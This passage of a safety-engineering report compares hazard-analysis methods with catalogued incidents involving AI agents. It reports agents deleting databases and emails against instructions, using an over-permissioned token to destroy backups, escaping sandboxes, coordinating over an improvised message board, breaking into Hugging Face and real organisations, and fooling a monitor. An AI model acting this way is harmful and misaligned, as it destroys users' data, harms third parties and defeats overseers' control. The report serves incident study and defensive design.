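1. Grigorev put the new website into the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent had advised him to keep them separate.
2. The state file was on his old computer. Without it, Terraform assumed that nothing existed yet and began to create duplicates. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process.
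3. He asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so the agent could compare the two.
4. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent announced that it would use `terraform destroy`, because this would be cleaner than deleting resources one at a time. That seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it continue.
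6. Nothing protected the database from deletion, and the automatic backups that he could see disappeared with it.

The laptop mistake explains only the duplicates, which were harmless. The agent deleted the platform because the old state file had changed what the same command would do. Each step was plausible on its own, and Grigorev had caught the first problem. He blames himself for relying too much on the agent and never fully testing the backups.

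The platform held two and a half years of coursework. AWS staff found a copy of the database that Grigorev could not see and restored it after 24 hours. Without that copy, he writes, the older courses would have been permanently lost.

Wang and colleagues label this incident "wrong target". They could not reproduce a version of it with any model, even though Grigorev's account is unusually detailed. The decisive moment came late in a long session, and an account written afterwards cannot include everything the agent had read by then.

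Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, compare the Replit and DataTalks.Club deletions with a third, from April 2026. A coding agent at the company PocketOS had trouble with a password, found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the live database and the backups stored beside it. They point out that in all three cases, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data was recovered from somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

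Users in less famous incidents often fare worse. In 40% of the reports by Zhong and colleagues that record whether the user recovered the files, the user permanently lost some or all of them.

### The inbox

Also in February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting emails anyway. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that her inbox was so large it triggered compaction. Compaction shortens the earlier part of a long session because the model can take in only a limited amount of text. Yue believes her instruction disappeared in the process.

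If she is right, the loss depended on at least four conditions:

- The agent had permission to delete emails, although its task was only to make suggestions.
- The requirement to wait for approval existed only as text in the conversation, and the software could drop that text without telling anyone.
- Yue had tried the same arrangement for weeks, but on a small test inbox. Those weeks of success were evidence about short sessions only.
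- She could not stop the agent from her phone, and had to run to the computer on which it was working.

The explanation is plausible but uncertain. Yue had tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive and said she might have missed one. Accounts of the damage also differ. Goldman (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Wang and colleagues report that it deleted more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

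GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the emails in 30 runs of the reconstructed incident. But Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which an agent lost an instruction through compaction, so this is at least a known problem.

### What the catalogues cannot show

None of the four collections includes the number of times agents ran without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate how often agents fail. ROGUE-AI's eligible incidents include 13 without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026, about seven times as many per month. The failure rate would have fallen if people used agents ten times as much in 2026, but more than tripled if they used them only twice as much. The lack of usage figures also prevents comparisons between companies. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of the 253 incidents and Microsoft's in 11, but Wang and colleagues think the counts mostly reflect how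 many people use each company's products and how openly they discuss them.

A single prolific source can change the results. In the registry, 24% of the 336 records of generative systems that acted involve actual harm. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of those records, none of which involve actual harm. Without that website, the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%.

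Comparisons within a catalogue can mislead too. In the registry's records, actual harm is more common for fully autonomous systems (54%) than for assistants (8%). But most of the records about assistants come from researchers who disclosed a flaw before anyone was hurt, so Kumar and colleagues do not treat the difference as evidence that autonomy is dangerous.

We also learn little about safeguards that worked, because news stories rarely cover a deletion that a confirmation screen prevented. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't describe how any safeguard performed. A catalogue of incidents can therefore suggest which safeguard was missing, but not how often that safeguard works elsewhere.

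A search can miss even public incidents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked 280 of the database entries their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in their study. At that rate, they missed about 230 in total, or a quarter of all relevant entries. None of the 23 required a new failure mode, which suggests that the list of modes is more complete than the list of incidents. The four catalogues also share many of their cases, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The Replit deletion, for example, appears in at least three of them.

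The largest gap in the four collections may be the failures that nobody notices. Users will probably notice a missing database, but a leak may leave no trace that they can see. In 8% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the affected user had found out, the user never had, and the report came from a security researcher. Unnoticed leaks could partly explain why ROGUE-AI has three times as many incidents of data loss in the wild as of disclosure. The calendar agent's email to Bob would probably not appear in any of the collections, because Bob might be too polite to mention the appointment and the user would have no reason to reread the message.

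## How much of the incident record would these methods have predicted?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a hazard analysis written before an agent was built with that agent's later incidents. The best substitute is to check which causes of known incidents each method requires analysts to consider. An analysis that considers only attackers could have covered at most 14% of the incidents of actual harm in ROGUE-AI, whereas 61% had causes that STPA requires analysts to consider for every command. Both figures are upper limits on what the methods would have predicted, and the first depends heavily on which collection of incidents we use.

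### The nearest things to a direct test

Carlucci and colleagues published their coding-agent study in June 2026, a month before the most widely covered incident in ROGUE-AI. In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that were supposed to be isolated. Wang and colleagues recount that some agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat through an internal repository of software packages and noticed agents in other sandboxes. One of them opened a message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

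The description of a generic AI company that Carlucci and colleagues analysed contains several of these ingredients. Among the risks that developers already recognise, it lists misconfigured sandboxes, models that discover unmonitored channels, and agents that communicate with each other to get around their individual restrictions. The researchers compiled this description from companies' public documents as the input to their analysis, so the match doesn't count as a successful prediction. Their study also concerned agents doing everyday coding work, not a cybersecurity evaluation. The case suggests that somebody in the industry had listed the risk and that listing it did not prevent the harm. We can't tell from it whether OpenAI had analysed this particular evaluation.

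*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) makes a more careful comparison, but between two methods. The researchers first used MAESTRO, a threat-modelling framework for agents, to list 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard that lets agents buy things for people. They then ran a program that applies STRIDE with the help of a language model, without showing it their list. The program's 124 entries covered 19 of the threats fully and 13 partly, and missed 16. Two outside security specialists agreed, after resolving one disagreement, that all 16 were valid threats that the matched ones did not already cover. The program did worst on accountability threats, such as missing evidence in a dispute, where it missed four of seven.

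The program found 67% of the items on another method's list. The researchers could not have calculated what share of actual failures it would predict, because no complete public deployment of the protocol existed yet.

### Matching causes to questions

ROGUE-AI assigns one root cause to each of its 72 incidents of harm in real use. The table pairs each cause with the question in each method that would most naturally raise it. The pairings are a judgement, and the percentages that follow are this report's own calculations from Wang and colleagues' counts.

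| Cause | Incidents | STPA | STRIDE | Attack tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | When is this command harmful? The answer names a target, such as the live database | None, unless the analyst counts accidents | Only under a feared event, such as "live data are lost" |
| Unchecked authority | 21 | When is this command harmful? The answer names a missing approval or limit | Elevation of privilege comes closest, but the agent already has the privilege | Only under a feared event |
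| Goal overreach | 10 | Why might the agent act outside its task? | Elevation of privilege, if the analyst treats the agent as the attacker | A root such as "the agent leaves its sandbox" |
| Instruction disregard | 7 | Why might the agent not follow the user's order? | None | Only under a feared event |
| Untrusted instruction (prompt injection) | 2 | Could an adversary cause this? | Tampering or elevation of privilege | A step in which the agent reads the attacker's text |
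| Untrusted component, or manipulation in conversation | 9, together with the next row | Could an adversary cause this? | Tampering or spoofing | A step in which the attacker supplies a tool or persuades the agent |
| Fabrication, or a recovery from an error that does the harm | (see above) | What if the feedback is false, or an earlier command failed? | None | Only under a feared event |

Sixty-two of the 72 incidents had no attacker. An analysis in which every scenario begins with an attacker can match at most the other ten (14%).

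Wrong target (23 incidents) and unchecked authority (21) together account for 44 incidents, or 61%. An STPA analyst asks when giving each command in the control structure would be harmful, and this question covers both categories. Each answer needs a context, so the analyst has to consider which database, which recipient, what amount and whose approval.

The 14% ceiling is more informative than the 61% ceiling, because an analyst who considers only attackers will not write down an accident. The 61% means only that STPA has a suitable question. On a generous reading, the table has an STPA question for every cause, so the ceiling for the whole method would be 100%. A question as general as "when is this command harmful?" covers almost everything in principle, so it is little help in predicting what an analyst would write.

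The blind relabelling put in doubt whether six of the incidents involved an attacker. If all six did, the most that an attacker-only analysis could have predicted would rise to 16 of the 72 incidents, or 22%. The relabelling also put 17 root causes in doubt, so the two leading causes' combined share of 61% could in theory be anywhere from 38% to 85%. The true range is probably narrower, since a disagreement between those two causes would not change their total.

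The choice of incident collection matters more. The broader registry compiled by Kumar and colleagues includes misuse by an agent's owner. There, an attacker-only analysis could match up to 47 of the 81 records (58%) in which a generative system acted and caused actual harm. The 14% is therefore a fair estimate for a team worried about its own well-meaning users, but a poor one for all harm involving agents.

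### A good question can get a bad answer

Nobody has measured how far below the ceiling a real STPA team would fall, but one of the rebuilt incidents shows how a team could fall short. Anthropic's Cowork agent was reorganising a user's documents, which were stored in Apple's iCloud, with only empty placeholders on the computer. The agent copied the placeholders to a new location and deleted the originals, and the documents were lost. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the situation, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code each destroyed the files in all three sessions.

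An STPA analyst would surely ask when deleting the originals is unsafe. The obvious requirement is that the agent copy them first, which it did. To find the actual hazard, the analyst must know that a file shown on the screen may be only a placeholder whose contents are not on the disk. Even a requirement to check the copy might not help, because a placeholder can pass the user's own check.

In this example the analyst asked the right question, filled in the cell and wrote a requirement, and the user would still have lost the documents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that the more detail a STAMP analysis contains, the more likely people are to mistake passing it for having a safe system. This mistake might be harder to question in a thorough table than in a short one.

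### Is 14% unfair to threat modelling?

STRIDE does not strictly require an attacker, and some analysts would count an accidental leak as information disclosure. Ten of the 72 incidents disclosed data. If none of those ten involved an attacker and STRIDE analysts found them all, the ceiling would be 20/72, or 28%. An analyst who also counted accidental data loss as tampering (32 incidents) and an agent's escape from its sandbox as elevation of privilege (10) could reach 62/72, or 86%, which is close to the ceiling for STPA.

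Published practice is closer to the narrow reading. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz say their version of STRIDE is needed to deal with "attack vectors", and the category that Bandara and colleagues added is for attacks specific to agents. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) draw on 23 experts to work out what reports of agent security incidents should contain. They describe security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders, and safety as protecting outsiders from the system. A security team that accepts this division may well see the indiscreet calendar email as outside its responsibility. Testing can also focus on attackers. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a well-known set of agent tests, start with one.

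A better defence of threat modelling is that fixing a weakness for security can also prevent an accident that nobody listed. The PocketOS deletion described by Kaya and colleagues, for example, depended on an access token with excessive permissions. A STRIDE analyst who asked what a thief could do with that token would have seen that it could delete the database and the backups stored beside it, and would have recommended a token with fewer permissions and separate backups. Both changes would have limited the damage. Counting matched scenarios leaves out this benefit.

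### Are attacks rare only for now?

The 14% also depends on how many attacks have succeeded so far. Of the 89 demonstrated attacks in ROGUE-AI, 88 involve an adversary. They include 76 prompt injections, of which 44 disclosed data and 27 made unauthorised changes. An analysis that considered only attackers could match 99% of the demonstrations and 55% of all eligible incidents (109 of 199).

The demonstrations prove that these attacks are possible, but not that criminals will use them.

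Google searched snapshots of the public web, each with two to three billion pages, for text that tries to instruct AI systems. Software looked for typical phrases, a language model sorted the results, and people checked them. Most of what they found was pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away. A few were crude attempts to steal data or delete files, and Google saw no large-scale use of the techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases still rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The search did not cover emails, calendar invitations or most social media, so it could easily have missed attacks aimed at particular people.

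One explanation, from Pustozerova and colleagues, is that attackers prefer phishing and stolen passwords because these are cheaper and more reliable. They support this with studies from 2023 and 2024, before agents were common. By August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) was reporting that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way.

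Better models may also partly explain the low number of real attacks. Wang and colleagues rebuilt twelve published injection exploits, and five current models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. In later attempts at eight of the twelve, with some missing product details restored, five succeeded against the older GPT-4.1-mini. But the rebuilt exploits used fixed text, and a determined attacker would keep changing it.

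If successful attacks became six times as common and accidents stayed the same, 60 incidents would involve an attacker and 62 would not, raising the attacker-only ceiling from 14% to 49%. That could happen within a few years, so a team designing an agent now should still do threat modelling, although the 14% is a reason not to rely on it alone.

### When every incident fits a category

Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with OWASP's list of ten risks for agents. They set aside 36 records as outside the list's scope, mostly failures of perception or planning in machines without a generative model. The other 451 each fit at least one of the ten categories. If a matching category counted as a prediction, the hit rate for those 451 would be 100%.

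The OWASP list did not predict all 451 records, because it was published in December 2025 and the registry's records go back to 2022. Kumar and colleagues assigned the categories after the events, and 175 of the records got theirs only from rules written for the purpose. They state that "coverage is not independent validation" and offer the categories as an index for finding similar cases, which seems a sensible use.

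The definitions also make full coverage easy. "Tool misuse" applies when an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its privileges, and "rogue agents" applies when an agent behaves harmfully outside its authorised scope. Together they cover almost anything harmful an agent could do. The 451 records have 964 category assignments, or 2.14 each, so a category picked at random, without any knowledge of the agent's design, fits 21% of the records on average.

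Looking for incidents that a catalogue does not cover is more useful. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) does this for ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI, and lists eight cases from the AI Incident Database.

Replit's deleted database shows what is wrong with broad categories. Suppose a Replit engineer had written one of the following lines before launch:

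| Entry | Matches the deletion? | What the team would change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Yes | Nothing in particular |
| The agent deletes data during a freeze on changes | Yes | Enforce the freeze in software |
| Development work can change live data, because both use one database | Yes | Separate the databases |
| The test suite wipes the production database | Only in the reconstruction | Give the tests a temporary database |

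The first entry describes the incident accurately but would not have helped anyone. The last entry would have pointed an engineer directly to the setting that connects the tests to live data. In the reconstruction by Wang and colleagues, changing that setting was enough to prevent the loss.

But the public accounts of the real incident describe unauthorised commands, not a test suite. A strict judge would therefore have to score the last entry as a miss, even if the engineer had responded to it by separating the databases, which would have prevented the deletion. The third entry is the best of the four because it names the design feature that made the harm possible, and it holds whichever command the agent ran. Researchers who want a meaningful hit rate should ask for entries at that level of detail.

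### A study that would settle the matter

Analysts would have to deposit a dated analysis with an outsider before launch and write it in a fixed format. Each entry would name a command, the context that makes it harmful, the loss that follows, and the design feature responsible. Without this format, the researchers could not count the entries. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists a hazard in which the tool's files are "in a corrupted, partially-written, inconsistent, or lost state", which could be counted as one entry or four.

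Researchers could match entries to incidents with rules adapted from *Beyond the Mandate*, which required a full match to agree on the component, the failure, its effect and the relevant conditions, but let a partial match miss a specific detail. The judges should not know which method produced an entry. They should also score the design feature separately, so that an analyst who found the right weakness gets some credit even if they imagined a thief exploiting it.

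The incident records would have to improve as well. Kumar and colleagues could not establish the agent's tool access for any of their 487 records, which makes it hard to match those failures with an analysis of tool calls. Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to record the agent's tools and their versions, its permissions, what it read from and wrote to memory, and the sequence of steps that led to the incident. European law requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that this may be too short for a compromise that develops slowly.

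The small number of recorded failures is another obstacle. Researchers would need roughly 95 independent failures for each method to have a good chance of distinguishing a hit rate of 60% from one of 40%. ROGUE-AI found only 72 incidents of real harm across all companies in almost two years. To collect enough failures, several companies would have to pool their records and include near misses, which they rarely publish.

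Researchers could do a smaller study now with the ROGUE-AI replications, which are public. They would write a design description for each rebuilt situation and for its matched control, which lacks only the hazard. Analysts would receive one of the two without knowing which. Listing the hazard would count as a hit if it was present and as a false alarm if the description was of the control. An analyst who wrote "tool misuse" every time would have equal hit and false alarm rates and get no credit.

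Analysts might recognise famous cases, although this may be less of a problem than it seems. When Wang and colleagues showed three language models the opening of each of the 108 replications, the models named the right incident for only 12. A more serious limitation is that whoever wrote the descriptions would already know where the hazard is. A sentence stating that the tests and the live site share a database reveals most of the answer, and the design documents of a real product might never have mentioned it.

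## What can an analysis not know before the model exists?

An obvious objection to design-stage analysis is that an agent's choices come from its model, so until the model has been trained there seems to be little to study except the tools.

The best reply is that an analyst can list the possible harms without knowing the model. The analyst assumes that the model may issue any command its permissions allow, with any content and at any time, and asks what harm could follow. Training makes some commands common and others rare, but it can't make the agent's software run a command it refuses. The list therefore depends on the tools, the permissions and whatever the tools can reach, all of which a team can know before it chooses a model.

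Wang and colleagues do something similar in code. Before they test a model on a rebuilt incident, they check that the harm is reachable, partly by running a script that always acts recklessly. If the script causes the harm, some agent could too. They then measure how often real models cause it. Unlike the measured rate, the reachability check doesn't depend on which models they test.

### What the worst case costs

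An analyst who assumes the worst has no probabilities, which makes it hard to decide what to fix first. Suppose the calendar agent could email the user's medical appointments to a journalist or mention one of them to Bob. To use invented numbers, the email would be 100 times as harmful but would happen once in a million sessions, while the disclosure to Bob would happen once in a hundred. If the disclosure to Bob counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm per session is 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001 for the email and 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 for the disclosure. A team that ranked the two by severity and had time to fix only one would fix the email, even though the disclosure to Bob has 100 times the expected harm.

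Testing the model later helps, but the result also depends on the software and instructions around it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during one cybersecurity test can fall by a factor of more than 100 when it runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. These preliminary experiments suggest that a probability guessed before the team has settled those details could be wrong by a factor of 100.

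Planning for the worst case also gives a team reasons to restrict the agent until it is hardly useful. An agent with `send_email` might send anything in the calendar to anyone, and the only sure way to rule that out is to remove the tool. OpenAI faced a similar choice with its sandboxes, and it let agents use an internal package service because many tasks required software packages. OpenAI describes its controls as a balance of security and utility, based on how it understood the threat at the time. A worst-case analyst would probably have objected to the package service, and the research team could fairly have answered that many tests would not run without it.

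### When the surroundings are not as described

The reply assumes that the analyst has described the agent's surroundings correctly. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives a formula that shows why this matters. The chance that an agent causes an effect outside its limits on a given attempt is

*e* = *a* × *b*

where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits and *b* is the chance that the surroundings let it succeed. Before the model exists, nobody knows *a*. If *b* is really zero, that doesn't matter. But if *a* is 0.01 and somebody has left a connection open, so that *b* is 1 instead of 0, then one attempt in a hundred succeeds where the designers expected none.

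In 20 of the 22 incidents that Bouke examined, the surroundings allowed the effect. That share is probably too high for attempts in general, because attempts blocked by a barrier rarely become published incidents. Bouke also warns that *a* depends on the surroundings, since an agent may try different things in different surroundings. So a team can't measure *a* once and reuse the number everywhere.

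### Anthropic's open connection

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and reported its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these tests, Anthropic's model, Claude, had to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests, the machines were actually online without either company knowing.

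In six runs, Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In four of those runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web address. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

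An analyst who trusted the written description would have considered an attack on a real company impossible. STPA offers some protection against this mistake, because an unsafe command stays in the table even when a safeguard is supposed to prevent it. An analyst could easily have written the entry "The agent attacks a system that belongs to a real organisation" for such a test, and it would have prompted somebody to ask what ensures that the target is fictional. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. This check does not require the model, because an ordinary program inside the test environment can try to reach an outside address.

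In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, it had rerun parts of the sessions with altered evidence and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

Testing the actual models before release did not lead Anthropic to anticipate the incidents either. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's limits. When it built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic could easily measure how often this happened, but only after someone had thought of the situation.

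A false assumption can also affect the feedback. When Anthropic tried a new monitor on the records, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. (The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August, but there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had internet access on purpose.)

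### OpenAI's shared service

OpenAI had barriers in place and had tested them. It intended most agents in training and testing to work separately, and many of them to have no internet access. But agents in separate sandboxes used the same package service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, notes that the service was not designed to keep its users' activity apart. Agents could notice one another and leave messages through it.

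The worst-case assumption, that a model may do anything its permissions allow, covers the message board but not the internet access. Agents could build the board with the access OpenAI had given them, so an analyst who made this assumption could have listed it. Their permissions did not allow internet access, and to get it they needed flaws in the package service that nobody had known about.

The analyst can also assume that any barrier may fail. It is more useful to let one barrier fail at a time, and ask what else would stop the agent and who would notice, than to let them all fail at once. If they all fail, the agent can reach nearly every system, and the analysis can't separate a good design from a bad one.

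At OpenAI, several people did notice something, but too little came of it. OpenAI and its technical report give these dates for 2026:

- **12 May:** An agent in a training run left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file.
- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent use a message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
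- **4 to 7 July:** The agents' activity made the package service unavailable. Security staff rebuilt it, which also erased the board, and testing resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents set up a new board and reached the internet again.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. The next day it connected them to the break-in, which Hugging Face had made public on 16 July.

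Sixty days passed between the first note and the break-in. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not realise that a message board existed or that communication between agents was significant. OpenAI already had software that monitored its coding agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is a judgement in hindsight, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert also might not have stopped the tests, since the alert on 27 June did not.

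The independent review supports only part of this history. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. They had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agent sessions, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The review did not cover the earlier training runs or OpenAI's response. The evidence that the agents communicated with each other is therefore strong, but the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone.

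OpenAI also tested agents on tasks that may have had no solution. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Bouke calculates that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely as the others to lead to this kind of coordination. The test's creators had already said that some tasks might be impossible. An STPA analyst could therefore have asked what an agent should do when it can't finish, and whether it has any way to say so. The same questions apply to Anthropic's January incident, in which the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

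### What Carlucci and colleagues had listed in June

Carlucci and colleagues published their analysis in June 2026, after agents had left the first notes but before OpenAI disclosed anything. It covered everyday coding work, so any comparison has to account for the difference in deployment.

| Entry published in June | What happened at OpenAI | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The safety team shuts an agent down too late, after it has produced something harmful | OpenAI began to stop the tests eight days after the break-in started | Close |
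| A warning exists but is delayed or lost before it reaches the person in control | A team saw the message board in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage were unaware of it | Close |
| The person in control knows that action is needed, but procedure causes a delay | On 27 June, staff advised that the test did not have to stop | Poor, because they did not think action was needed |
| The person in control sees the behaviour correctly, but it falls outside their idea of a threat | On 27 June, responders traced the activity correctly, and the test continued | Plausible |
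| The agent works faster than people can detect a problem and intervene | Agents went from one part of Hugging Face's systems to several clusters of machines in under 13 hours | Close, but very general |
| An agent blocked by a restriction finds another route | Agents got around their isolation | Partial, because the entry concerns an engineer's change of permissions and a missing shell command |

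The entry about an unfamiliar threat may be the most interesting. OpenAI does not explain why the staff let the test continue, but it says that agents can behave in ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

The entries about late shutdown and lost warnings are good candidates for successful predictions, but they are broad. Both fit Anthropic's incidents, which had a different cause and took months to discover. None of the six would be a full match under the strict rule in *Beyond the Mandate*.

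Some important parts of the incident are missing from the analysis. Its eight hazards are:

- permissions beyond what the task needs
- output that nobody has checked independently
- feedback that only software has filtered
- safeguards that don't match the model
- tasks beyond what the agent has been validated for
- work that is too fast for its overseers
- safety checks that the agent itself has influenced
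- dependencies that prevent a safe shutdown

None of these is about agents working together or designers who wrongly believe that agents are isolated. The 35 types of loss scenario do not include agents that pool their efforts either. All six losses are losses to the AI company, so harm to a business like Hugging Face could count only through its effect on the AI company's reputation, finances or legal position. The researchers chose this boundary deliberately and treated society as a separate stakeholder.

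OpenAI may have had a more specific warning from another source. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, mentions media reports that someone had warned the company that its training approach could lead to incidents like this one, but does not say who gave the warning or what it contained.

### Would the diagram have shown the message board?

A control structure drawn in the usual way would probably not show copies of an agent communicating with each other. It normally has one box for each kind of controller, so thousands of copies become a single box, and no line connects a box to itself. The control structure by Carlucci and colleagues has one coding agent. Their FRAM diagram includes the company's infrastructure, but only as a stable supplier of computing power, files and network access. Nothing flows from the agent back into the infrastructure, so the diagram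 could not show agents leaving messages there.

Their description of a typical AI company came closer, because it warns generally about unmonitored channels. It names several known channels, such as code changes, internal messages and forwarded emails, but not a package service, so somebody still had to connect the general risk to that service.

A data-flow diagram that shows at least two agents makes it easier to ask, for each service they share, what one agent can write and what the other can read. To answer, the analyst needs to know how the service works but doesn't need to know anything about the model. The list could be long at a large company, where agents may share logs, caches and many other services.

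Whether agents would use such a channel is a separate question. After the incident, OpenAI searched its training records and found rare cases in which agents had improvised ways to communicate without being given a tool for it. The company believes they were extending habits from other training that taught agents to work together.

A test with 100 agents could easily miss behaviour this rare, even though only one agent is needed to begin it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a board on its own, and that the agents act independently. The chance that at least one of 100 does so is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. Among 20,000 agents it is about 86%, and OpenAI's tests in July involved tens of thousands. These figures are only a rough guide, because copies of one model working on similar tasks are not really independent.

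Once one agent has started a board, the others only have to find it to join. METR found that more than 50 agents joined OpenAI's main board within a few hours.

### Frequency, imagination and false assumptions

The clearest example of what an analyst can't know before the model exists is how often an agent will do something. The analyst can't know how often the calendar agent will mention the medical appointment, how many agents will post on a board, or how long an agent will keep trying an impossible task. Even after training, the answers apply only to the setup in which they were measured.

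The analyst missed the link between agents mainly through a failure of imagination. To list the channel, it was enough to notice that one agent could write where another could read, and waiting for the model would not have made that easier to see on the diagram. The analyst did not need to foresee the agents' motives, which would have been very difficult. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, and they were worried about a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain.

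It is harder to say whether an analysis could catch false assumptions before the model exists. Somebody could have discovered Anthropic's open network connection before any model ran. The weakness of OpenAI's isolation depended partly on the models, because the company had tested its sandbox but the agents found flaws that the tests had missed. The strength a barrier needs depends on how good the model is at getting past it, which a team can only forecast before the model exists.

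## Which design changes follow, and do they prevent harm?

A hazard analysis ends with requirements, which a team can meet in stronger or weaker ways. For example, to keep private details out of the calendar agent's emails, the team could remove the mail tool or add a sentence to the agent's instructions. Experiments from 2026, most of them in simulations, suggest that software limits prevent more harm than instructions do.

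Safety engineers have long ranked such options. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military systems, calls for eliminating hazards where possible and minimising the risk where it is not. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence purchasing, the order of preference is a design without the hazard, then design changes that make an accident rarer or less severe, then added safety devices, and finally warnings and procedures. AcqNotes also gives a rule that, without a waiver, a written advisory may not be the only protection against the most severe hazards. An instruction in an agent's prompt is much like a written advisory.

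For agents, a similar order has six levels, strongest first:

| Change | Example | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool or permission | The calendar agent loses `send_email`, and ordinary software sends a fixed notice with the new time | A later version gives the tool back |
| Separate the agent from valuable data | Replit now keeps development and live data in two databases | The agent finds a password for the live one |
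| Make the action reversible | After the PocketOS deletion, the hosting company began to delay deletions | Nobody notices before the delay ends |
| Require confirmation | The calendar user reads each email before it goes out | The user approves without reading |
| Warn the agent | A tool's output states that the tests will wipe the live database | The agent reads the warning and continues |
| Instruct the agent | Jason Lemkin told Replit's agent to change nothing during the freeze | The agent ignores or loses the instruction |

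The order is only a starting point. Delaying deletions does not help if Bob has already read a diagnosis, and removing one permission achieves little if another permission allows the same harm.

### Defences in the rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues tested defences on 62 of their 108 replications, the offline copies of reported incidents. They took each defence from the incident's report or the vendor's fix. For 25 of the 62, they also wrote an adaptive variant, in which the same harmful action takes a different form. The table adds up the results for the five models:

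| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions in adaptive variants |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, or labels on untrusted text | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls, such as lists of permitted actions, limited credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

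Without defences, the models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions. The rows cover different incidents, so their percentages are not a fair way to rank the defences. The confirmation result is also narrower than it looks, because each model's 27 sessions cover only nine settings, with three sessions per setting.

Most of the checks that failed against adaptive variants matched the text of an action. One blocked the web paths that a site asks automated visitors to avoid. When the researchers put the same data at an unlisted path, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions. Another scanned outgoing messages for account balances but missed balances in an attached file. Data-flow tracking held up better because, like the information-flow rules for the calendar agent, it follows the data rather than the wording.

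### When a real person confirms

The simulated user approved only actions requested in the task. It never got tired or misread a prompt, so its perfect score shows what confirmation could achieve with an ideal reviewer.

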